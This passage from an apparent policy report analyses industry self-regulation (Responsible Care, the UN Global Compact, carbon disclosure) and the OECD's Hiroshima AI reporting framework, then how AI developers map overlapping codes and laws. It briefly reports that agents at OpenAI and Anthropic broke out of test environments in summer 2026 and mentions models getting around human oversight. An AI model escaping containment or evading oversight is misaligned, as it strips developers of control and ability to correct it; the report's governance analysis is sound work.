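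The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because that method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

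Later researchers tried harder to separate the effect of joining from differences between the firms that joined and those that did not. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used factors that should affect a firm's decision to join but not directly affect its pollution, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. Using data on 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

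The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. They estimated a reduction of about three accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%, with one method, but only 0.66 per 100 plants with another. The contrast with pollution makes sense if companies act mainly to protect themselves. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine emissions.

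The trade association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. By 2002, only 25% of the programme went beyond legal requirements, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. Berliner and Prakash cited a draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) as evidence that members began to pollute less than non-members once certification began. But the published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A likely reason is that the codes dealt with procedures, so an auditor could approve a plant whose emissions had not fallen. Audits of AI management systems could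 fail in the same way.

The US nuclear power industry has a better record. Its operators run an institute that inspects their plants, and King and Lenox cite research that found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute has twice passed its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need both impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The results of certification in the chemical industry fit this view, since certification added auditors but no regulator to back them.

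### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000, and more than 10,000 companies had joined by 2020. Its ten principles cover human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive send a letter of support, and then files yearly progress reports, which the UN does not verify. The UN expels members only for repeatedly failing to report. The scheme's designers hoped companies would learn from one another and come to share values.

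Berliner and Prakash studied 2,950 US firms from 2000 to 2010, using analysts' ratings that count strengths and concerns separately. A firm could earn a strength fairly cheaply, for example by adopting a human rights policy. Concerns covered problems that cost more to fix, such as hazardous waste and labour abuses by suppliers. After firms joined the Compact, their strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations relative to non-members' over the same years, but their concerns also rose, by about 0.7. Drawing on these results and two other methods meant to account for differences between joiners and other firms, Berliner and Prakash concluded that members had taken cheap, visible steps while doing worse on more important problems.

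Only 42 of the firms were members, so a few unusual companies could have affected the result. Analysts may also look harder at a company that has just joined a UN scheme, which would raise both scores. Berliner and Prakash tested for this, but their test could not fully control for differences between individual firms.

Ownership may matter too. Jun Li and Andrew Wu, in *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, tracked harmful incidents at companies around the world from 2007 to 2015. Privately held companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the UN Global Compact, but publicly listed companies did not. Li and Wu attribute the difference to conflicts between shareholders and other stakeholders. Kosdrosky (2017) reports that Li and Wu found an exception for listed companies with well-known consumer brands, whose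 shareholders have more to lose from a scandal.

In *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, Thrall (2021) found a clearer benefit. He looked at whether large multinationals publicly answered allegations of misconduct that a human-rights group had put to them. Compact members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply (plausible range 5 to 24). A reply costs far less than improving conditions at a supplier's factory, but it can draw attention to the complaint. Thrall argues that association with the UN makes a company's defence more credible. Association with the OECD might do the same for companies that file Hiroshima reports, which would help critics get answers even if the companies changed nothing else.

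### Climate reporting, from voluntary to compulsory

The first companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions did so voluntarily, in inconsistent formats that made the reports hard to compare. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an expert group set up by the G20's Financial Stability Board, recommended a common approach. According to *Unmitigated?*, comparable reports gave regulators a framework they could standardise, and mandatory standards now incorporate it. *Unmitigated?* describes AI reporting as being at the start of the same process, with the Hiroshima reporting framework as an initial attempt at standardisation.

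The best evidence that reporting changed what companies did comes from Britain, which in 2013 adopted a law that required listed companies to disclose their emissions but did not limit them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that the affected companies still cut their emissions by about 8% relative to a group of European firms. An earlier draft put the cut at 14–18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put it at about 16%. The size of the cut is therefore uncertain, but both studies found that emissions fell.

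The British law came four years before the TCFD's recommendations, which makes it harder to argue that reporting moved steadily from voluntary to mandatory. The 8% estimate is good evidence that compulsory reporting reduced emissions, but not that voluntary reporting did, or that governments need a voluntary stage before they legislate.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the chemical companies of 1989, AI developers share a reputation that one company's accident could damage, mostly set their own targets, and report on themselves. They therefore have much the same incentives to join a scheme and then do little.

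The biggest difference is that a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever emits it, while there is no agreed unit for measuring the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. *Unmitigated?* adds that many AI risks have not yet caused harm, so there are no past rates to work from, and that AI changes too quickly for past incidents to be a reliable guide. If a government required companies to report their AI risks, they might write longer reports without reducing those risks. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is currently one of them. Compulsory reports of serious incidents may eventually make it possible to count them, but the count would still miss disasters that have not happened.

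Emissions are also an imperfect measure if they cover only a company's own operations and the energy it buys. Emissions from its suppliers and customers are on average 11.4 times as high, according to a figure quoted in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. An AI developer could similarly miss much of the harm from its model, which may occur at companies that deploy it.

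There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, and the twenty Seoul companies are too few for most of the statistical methods described above. Small numbers could make cooperation easier, because one or two large companies may value the industry's reputation enough to bear most of the burden of protecting it. Having few companies probably helped the nuclear operators cooperate, but regulation also limited competition between them, whereas AI developers are racing one another.

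The last difference is how quickly the industry changes. Responsible Care took 16 years to require outside certification, and at that pace the Hiroshima Code would require it in 2039. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a scheme that improved that slowly would always be checking practices designed for much older systems.

### What the theories predict about AI firms

- **Reputation:** Companies with well-known consumer products will sign more pledges and publish more than those that sell only to businesses. Listed companies without such products will have the worst record of keeping their promises.
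- **Regulation:** New promises will cluster around debates on legislation, and companies will weaken or neglect them when the threat recedes.
- **Imitation:** Later safety frameworks will resemble the first few closely, even where the companies' models and customers are very different.
- **One standard:** Companies will apply the EU's testing requirements to their models worldwide, but will limit features that are easy to switch off to the places that require them.
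- **Self-protection:** Companies will do better at guarding their model weights, which are valuable to them, than at preventing harms that fall mainly on other people.
- **Symbolic adoption:** Policies and committees will multiply, while full access for outside testers and delayed releases remain rare. If several companies held back profitable models because their own frameworks required it, this prediction would be wrong.

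## What firms reported under the Hiroshima framework

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations under the Hiroshima reporting framework. The reports follow a common questionnaire, so readers can compare what a frontier developer, a telecoms operator and a firm with a few staff chose to disclose on the same subject.

### How the scheme works

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations took part, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that sell AI auditing and compliance services. They came from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. No French or Italian organisation joined, although Italy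 had asked for the scheme. After the pilot, the OECD planned to compare its draft with existing reporting schemes, shorten it where possible and build an online form.

The OECD launched the first full version of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* in February 2025, with 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code | One thing companies had to describe |
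|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risk | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How they classify AI risks |
| 2. Managing risk and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How they protect model weights |
| 3. Transparency reports | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | What they publish about each system's limits |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | How they train staff in their risk policies |
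| 5. Content provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | How users can tell they are dealing with AI |
| 6. Safety research | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What research they fund on social and environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | What they do for digital literacy |

Only one question, on whether a company uses incident reports to help identify risks, was marked for a yes-or-no answer. The others had no set format or length, and several combined multiple questions. The question on information security had five parts, so a company could write a page about access controls without saying whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and still appear to have answered.

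Under the OECD's rules, companies must answer every question and file again at least once a year. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, no answer is missing and the links work. They may privately ask for further evidence, but they don't check whether the answers are true. Companies that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire have their logos shown under the "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD stresses that the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

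The OECD can remove a company that goes more than a year without a new report, but it seems lenient. At the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that filed in the first round had passed that limit, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, and the OECD's public list still included their old reports.

### Who filed in the first round

Published counts of the first round differ mainly because people counted at different times.

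| Date | Total reports | What had arrived | Who uses this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | The first wave | Japan's communications ministry |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital | The OECD's study of September 2025 |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys | The OECD in 2026 |

*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the first 19 filers as companies, though one was a school. CAIDP's chronology lists only 17 in the first wave, omitting two of the smallest. The OECD states on its website that its 2025 study analysed all 25 reports, but the study covered 20, and the other five arrived after it was published.

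Besides the nine Japanese organisations, Bogen and colleagues counted seven American ones, two Canadian and two German. Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy filed a report, although their governments were among the seven behind the Code. Of the 24 organisations, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten.

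The organisations that filed reports ranged from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea and a tiny German consultancy called Data Privacy and AI. The school and the consultancy qualify because the OECD defines an advanced AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. The 24 reports therefore did not all come from the kind of developer the G7 had in mind. Of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in the first round.

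Two of the other Seoul companies, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, are based in the United Arab Emirates. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from that country and 12 other Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, were ineligible.

Some of the organisations that helped design the framework did not use it either. Seventeen sat on the task force that advised the OECD, and fewer than half of them filed. Bogen and colleagues give the number but not the names. A few may have had no AI system to report on, since the OECD also drew on universities and civil society groups. Even so, such low participation among its designers reflects poorly on the questionnaire. Participation was better in the Partners Community, where most developers and deployers filed.

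### What the OECD found in the first 20 reports

The OECD published its study *How are AI developers managing risks?* in September 2025. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists ten findings from the study. Those on risk, security, governance and provenance are the most directly relevant to the Code.

Companies reported combining numerical tests with expert judgement to evaluate risks. Many used red-teaming, and some used AI tools to help test their systems. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced methods, while other organisations assessed the risks of particular applications. The thresholds are the most concrete of these practices, but they are weak evidence that the Hiroshima Code itself changed anything, because the Code does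 not call for them and companies had already promised them at Seoul.

Companies commonly used several layers of security. They tested systems in secure environments, released them in stages, filtered training data and moderated outputs. They also used ordinary cybersecurity methods, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its systems, and "zero-trust" networks, which check the identity of users and devices each time they request access. A few companies were studying the security problems that artificial general intelligence might pose.

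Companies had mostly fitted AI governance into their existing structures by adding dedicated teams, specialised committees and board oversight. They also reported incident response plans. How much they told the public depended on whom they sold to. Consumer companies published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and limits, while companies that sell to other businesses disclosed most information in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

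Provenance was the weakest of the four areas. Most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design. Only larger firms were trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools, and adoption was limited.

The contrast between strong security and weak provenance fits the prediction that companies will protect themselves first, since a stolen model hurts its developer while an unmarked fake video mostly hurts someone else. But the contrast could also be because companies can buy mature security products, while reliable watermarks for text are still hard to make.

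The OECD also described trends that its evidence could not establish. It wrote that investment in safety research was "growing" and that companies were more willing to share lessons from failures, but this was the first round of reports, with no earlier ones to compare. It had even less support for its conclusion that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception", because the 20 organisations had volunteered to be transparent and their reports provide very little evidence about the thousands of others.

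### What Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology found

Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and advocacy organisations, read 24 reports and were more critical. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one co-author has since joined Amazon Web Services. These ties may have affected the analysis, but the group still criticised what large developers had submitted.

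The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's was the longest, followed by TELUS Digital's with 43 pages, Salesforce's with 34 and OpenAI's with 30. Anthropic's had 10. Length is a poor guide to effort or safety. TELUS Digital wrote the second-longest report even though it marked several sections "not applicable", saying it does not deploy advanced AI systems. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote more than twice as many pages as Anthropic.

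Companies also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. These differences make answers hard to compare even when they look alike. If one company describes how it tests its flagship model and another how it tests its products in general, a reader cannot tell which company tests more.

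About a third of the reports relied heavily on links. Some companies used links to add detail to an answer. Others, more often large firms with a lot of published material, used them instead of an answer. A linked page can change after the company files. If it does, the report no longer records what the company claimed at the time, and readers can't use it to check whether the company kept its word. Another third or so of the reports referred readers to their own earlier answers.

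The OECD caused some of the vagueness by phrasing many questions as "Does your organization do X?", which let companies say yes without elaborating. They tended to write that they had policies on privacy without explaining, for instance, how they hide personal details in training data. They gave even less detail on who is responsible for a risk and what that person does about it.

Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates or test scores. Without these, a company that red-teamed its model for an afternoon could truthfully give the same answer as one that did so for six months.

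The reports' most serious defect as evidence of adoption is that most organisations did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they were planning or trying out. A reader who mistook plans and trials for established practice, such as a plan to hire outside testers, would overestimate how widely organisations had adopted the Code, and could not tell from the reports by how much.

Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny, although best able to answer fully, sometimes gave the least detail and instead directed readers to system cards and policies they had written for other purposes. Participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking of reports because it could punish honesty. Their objection is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness might rank below one that hides it. But if customers cannot tell good practice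 from bad, a careful company gains little by reporting.

### One question answered in three ways

The first question on the form was how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The Hiroshima Code calls on companies to reduce unreasonable risks but does not define them, so a company's answer should show which risks it considers unreasonable.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer is one sentence referring the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. Anthropic answered 32 of the 39 questions only by referring to other pages. In the other seven answers, which are more informative, Anthropic wrote that all new staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, and that it publishes a system card or an addendum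 with every model release. Outsiders can check the second claim by looking for the card or addendum when a new model is released.

This approach is reasonable for a company that answers to several disclosure schemes, because one page is easier to keep accurate than five and may contain more than would fit on a form. But the framework is meant to let readers compare companies, and someone who reads only the filed reports learns nothing about what Anthropic considers an unreasonable risk.

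By contrast, according to Bogen and colleagues, telecoms operators and IT services firms wrote methodical reports that treated AI risk much like any other business risk, managed through the company's existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. This approach makes it fairly clear who has to approve a project, but it helps less with dangers peculiar to advanced AI, which these companies hardly discussed. That may be reasonable for an operator that mainly runs customer-service chatbots, but less so for one that trains its own large models.

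Small developers often gave fuller answers on assessing and testing risk than on governance, probably because a firm with eight employees has no committees to describe. Some wrote in the style of an audit and cited many standards to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed real content with advertising. Data Privacy and AI, which doesn't build AI systems, explained how it advises clients. A very small firm may therefore give a more direct answer than Anthropic, but its technology is much less dangerous and it hopes to win business with its report.

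Bogen and colleagues suggest that a better answer would explain how the company decides which risks come first, whether it covers everyday harms as well as extreme ones, and who makes the decision when the risk is high. The company with the vulnerability-finding model could say in two sentences, without revealing secrets, that it treats a risk as unreasonable if the model lets an unskilled person break into a well-defended network, and that its head of security can block a release.

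### What version 2.0 changed

Participants in the first round wanted drop-down menus, separate questions for different kinds of organisation and yearly updates, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The OECD (2026) made most of these changes in version 2.0 of the framework, which it launched in Paris on 28 May 2026 after a pilot with organisations from seven countries.

Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description. If the form lists outside testing as an option, for example, a reader can count the companies that tick it and read how each one does it. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* presents this as the main gain in comparability. The new form also covers AI agents and has a question where organisations can describe settings in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. This wording is closer to the language agreed at Seoul than anything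 in the Hiroshima Code is.

| Criticism of the first version | What version 2.0 does | Does it meet the criticism? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies did not know which role to answer for | Separates model developers, application developers and deployers | Largely |
| Open questions made answers hard to compare | Adds tick boxes to several questions | Partly, since the descriptions can still be vague |
| The form was too much work for small firms | Simplifies and structures it | Probably, judging by who has filed |
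| It ignored newer technology | Adds questions on agents | Yes |
| Links replaced answers | Still allows links, which the OECD checks for access | No |
| Companies gave few figures | Lets them cite tools from an OECD catalogue | Barely, since naming a tool is not giving a result |
| Plans looked like current practice | No change announced | No |
| Nobody checked the answers | The OECD still does not verify them | No |

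The OECD mainly fixed problems that made the form awkward to complete, leaving the answers hard to trust. This is unsurprising, given whom it consulted. Salesforce, which has filed under both versions, contributed to the second, according to the company's Paula Goldman in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Companies that have struggled with a form know best where it is confusing, but they have less reason to ask for harder questions. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in its own practices.

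Two of Bogen and colleagues' other proposals would have gone further. Under the first, companies would name any independent auditor who had checked a report, and state which parts the auditor checked and what they found. Under the second, companies would update their reports after events such as a serious incident or a big jump in a model's abilities. Developers now release several models a year, so an annual report can be out of date for most of the year.

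### A report without a named risk

*Unmitigated?* criticizes version 2.0 for letting a company file without naming any AI risk it faces. Some answer options refer to particular areas of risk, but the company never has to list the risks it faces or match each safeguard to the risk it is supposed to reduce.

A bank that uses AI to approve loans could truthfully tick the boxes for testing and human oversight, describe its risk committee and attach its ethics principles. It could do all this without mentioning that the system might turn down applicants because of their ethnicity, or that fraudsters might learn to fool it. A reader could not tell whether the committee had ever discussed either problem.

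The paper proposes three tiers of reporting as a remedy. Every large company would report on a short common list of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. It would then add the risks to which its sector is especially vulnerable, such as fraud for a bank, and finally the risks specific to its role as a developer or deployer. *Unmitigated?* argues persuasively that these reports need not help attackers, because a company can acknowledge a weakness in general terms without describing its defences, as American public companies already do for cybersecurity.

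The proposal would also lengthen the form, which the OECD has just shortened to attract small firms. The tiers would help limit the added length for small firms, because a small legal-research company would have far fewer risks to cover than OpenAI. An optional question would be of little use, since the companies with the worst risks would be the most likely to skip it.

### Who has filed under version 2.0

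By the end of November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 new reports, 31 published on 2 October and four in November. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round had filed again.

France had no reports in the first round and ten in the second, more than any other country. Japan had eight, the United States seven, Canada four and South Korea two, while Germany, India, Luxembourg and Romania had one each. Britain and Italy had none in either round. The new French filers include the Paris transport operator RATP and Jus Mundi, a legal-research company. Companies seem to file when their own government takes an interest. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, and Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process, led the first round.

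Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI were the clearest frontier developers among the 35, and Google appears to have filed as well. Amazon had pledged to use version 2.0, but its only report was from October 2025. Mistral AI had pledged but never filed. Meta, Nvidia and xAI had not filed under either version. With Cohere's report, six of the twenty Seoul companies had ever filed a Hiroshima report.

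The pledges were a poor guide to who would report. The OECD (2026) announced more than 50 pledges at the launch, and about twenty of those organisations had filed reports six months later. Fourteen organisations that were not on the list of pledges also filed, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. Some of the missing reports may still come, because the OECD has given companies more time.

### First findings on AI agents

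The OECD had planned to review the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but that review has not appeared. In *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, OECD staff wrote that the analysis would now include reports filed by 15 January 2027. In the meantime, they have begun a series of short articles on the first 31 reports. The articles give the staff's own views, not the OECD's official position.

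The second article, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, came out on 1 December. It found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, ranging from a few internal research assistants to features across thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage those risks over a system's life.

These figures are more useful than most from the first round, when the OECD wrote of "many" organisations or "a small number". But they are still based on what companies claim, so the twenty could include both a company that held one workshop on agents and one with a permanent team.

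Only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system around an agent: the tools it can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten employees, checks what each AI tool could do without a human acting, so even a very small firm can evidently do this kind of assessment. It matters because an agent with harmless instructions can do serious damage if someone has connected it to the wrong network. When agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in summer 2026, the danger came partly from the systems around them, and a company that had tested only the model would have missed it.

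## How firms fit overlapping codes and laws into one governance system

By late 2026 Anthropic had signed the Seoul and New Delhi commitments, the Paris Call and the EU Code of Practice. It had also filed Hiroshima reports and had to obey California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act was due to apply from 1 January 2027. These texts share many requirements. Anthropic writes on its public page about voluntary commitments that it found "considerable overlap in their core requirements". Companies therefore try to do each piece of work once and use the results for several texts.

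### The working method

*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes how a company prepares a Hiroshima report, from choosing a team to updating the answers each year. A company that faces several codes can extend this method in six steps.

1. The company lists every expectation. It breaks each text into single demands and notes which models each one covers, whether it is binding and when it falls due. On model weights, the list would include action 6 of the Hiroshima Code, commitment 6 of the EU Code and SB 53's requirement to describe how the company secures unreleased weights.
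2. It matches the demands to shared controls. A control is a specific practice that one person can carry out and another can check, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. That control helps to meet all three demands.
3. Where demands differ, it either follows the strictest one everywhere or keeps a local annex, meaning a separate rule for one place. The strictest version suits safety testing, because the company usually trains one model for all its markets. An annex suits a form that only one regulator wants.
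4. It gives each control an owner. Ema and her co-authors recommend a coordinator who can bring together managers, lawyers and engineers. Under the EU Code, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development, so a company may have to split a job.
5. It keeps one dated set of evidence, including test results, approvals and access logs. The longest retention period decides how long to keep it. The EU Code's ten years for most safety records would also cover the five years for which SB 53 makes companies keep unredacted versions of what they publish.
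6. It writes several reports from that evidence. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the AI Office receives a full report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. The public can have a shorter version. California accepts a system card if it contains the required information.

Microsoft's contributors to the handbook say they built the company's Hiroshima report from its frontier safety framework, its internal AI standard and its existing transparency report, and that legal, technical and policy staff reviewed the drafts. The Japanese telecoms operator KDDI used a generative AI model to draft answers to the questionnaire from public sources within seconds, and staff then checked them. This saves time and avoids leaking secrets, but a report drafted only from public documents can tell readers little that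 is new.

### NIST, ISO and the Frontier Model Forum

Many companies organise their controls around NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which groups the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's uses and possible harms, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the company does about the results. A company can use these headings to sort the requirements of almost any code. The framework is voluntary and, like the Hiroshima Code, does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

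ISO/IEC 42001 is more formal, and auditors can certify organisations against it. It contains requirements for setting up, running and continually improving an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Anthropic holds a certificate and presents such certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks".

A certificate is good evidence that a company has a working system for reviewing risks, and better evidence than the company's own word. It does not show that any particular model is safe, that the company's risk thresholds are low enough or that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. A company could set a reckless threshold, follow its own procedure and keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover only some products or offices, so buyers should check its scope.

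The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published guidance on questions that these general standards leave open, including what a frontier safety framework should contain, how to set thresholds and how to test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI lists the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use when it assesses risks. The guidance gives competitors a shared vocabulary, which makes their documents easier to compare. But the companies that follow the guidance also wrote it, and they have little reason to agree on a rule that would delay their own models.

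### What crosswalks can and cannot show

A crosswalk is a table that records the second step of the method. NIST has published crosswalks between its framework and other governments' guidance, including Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and Japan's AI guidelines for business. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to file a Hiroshima report, matches each section of the questionnaire to actions of the Code.

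Matching two texts takes judgement, and even official tables can differ. The OECD's questionnaire links its section on safety research to actions 1, 7 and 8, while the Japanese guide links the same section only to 1 and 8, though the difference is harmless here.

Outside researchers have made crosswalks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints extracts from twelve companies' frameworks beside the matching passages of the EU Code and SB 53. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares industry practice with the Code's safety measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, set those measures beside companies' own policies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the EU Code and SB 53 together for employees of AI companies, including how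 to report concerns.

Anthropic has published its own crosswalk, a commitments page that lists the related pledges under each practice. Anthropic lists the Hiroshima Code and the New Delhi commitments under its research on how people use AI, but only the Seoul commitments under its work on identifying risks. It also keeps earlier versions of the page for each half-year since January 2025, which partly solves the problem of Hiroshima reports linking to pages that later change.

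The labels name the Hiroshima Code but not the action concerned, so they are too broad to show whether Anthropic keeps a pledge. A crosswalk that matches subjects in this way can hide large differences in how much a company does about them. For example, under the heading on marking AI-generated content, which carries the Hiroshima label, Anthropic writes that it has explored developments in watermarking and is preparing to comply with the law. This is relevant to action 7 but falls short of having a working watermark.

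### One framework for Seoul, the EU and California

A frontier safety framework is the document that companies can reuse most easily, because three major texts call for one.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | What a company can write once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set the point at which severe risk becomes intolerable | Define measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds | A table of tiers for each risk |
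| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk stays above the threshold | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use | A rule that a named body must accept the remaining risk first |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights | Name the attackers the company will defend against, and meet that goal | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | A list of attackers and controls |
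| Outside testing | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions | Describe how third parties assess risks and safeguards | The testers' role and access |
| Changes | Explain them publicly | Send the AI Office the new version within five business days | Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | A dated record of changes |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to being such a document. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements. It is both the framework SB 53 requires and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. OpenAI merged the two texts' definitions by using "systemic risk" for the risks either text covers. It adopted the Code's four risk categories and added California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

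OpenAI describes three tiers of model ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the highest cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it.

Some parts of OpenAI's framework apply only in particular jurisdictions. One American company is responsible for complying with SB 53, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU Code, and its directors oversee risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's promise of a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework applies only in connection with the EU Code. This fits the earlier prediction that companies will use one set of tests worldwide but apply easily separated duties only where they are required.

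Merging the texts appears to have left gaps. The EU Code calls for measurable risk tiers for every systemic risk a company identifies. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks but has published no tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The version of its framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

The other gap concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, but OpenAI writes that its processes apply to internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. This narrower wording is a weakness, given the escapes from test environments in summer 2026.

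OpenAI does not mention the Seoul commitments in the document, though the document's tiers and deployment rule would help meet them. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is more useful for meeting the Seoul promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous, because the version METR quotes requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" abilities even during development.

Anthropic also keeps two documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Its commitments page links both to the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima Code. Anthropic first described the compliance framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 its description also included harmful manipulation, the remaining risk on the EU Code's list, so Anthropic has apparently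 widened the framework to serve both California and the EU.

Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Keeping this policy separate from the official compliance framework also has a legal advantage. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, so breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy may carry less legal risk. The state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents. The compliance framework is therefore the better starting point for finding out what a company must do, while the voluntary policy is a statement of intent.

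### One incident under four texts

Incident reporting is harder to combine because each code or law has its own triggers and deadlines. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains New York's.

| Text | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | When the clock starts |
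|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, action 4 | An "incident", which the Code does not define | Other developers, governments, civil society and academics | None | Never |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days | When the company learns that its model was involved |
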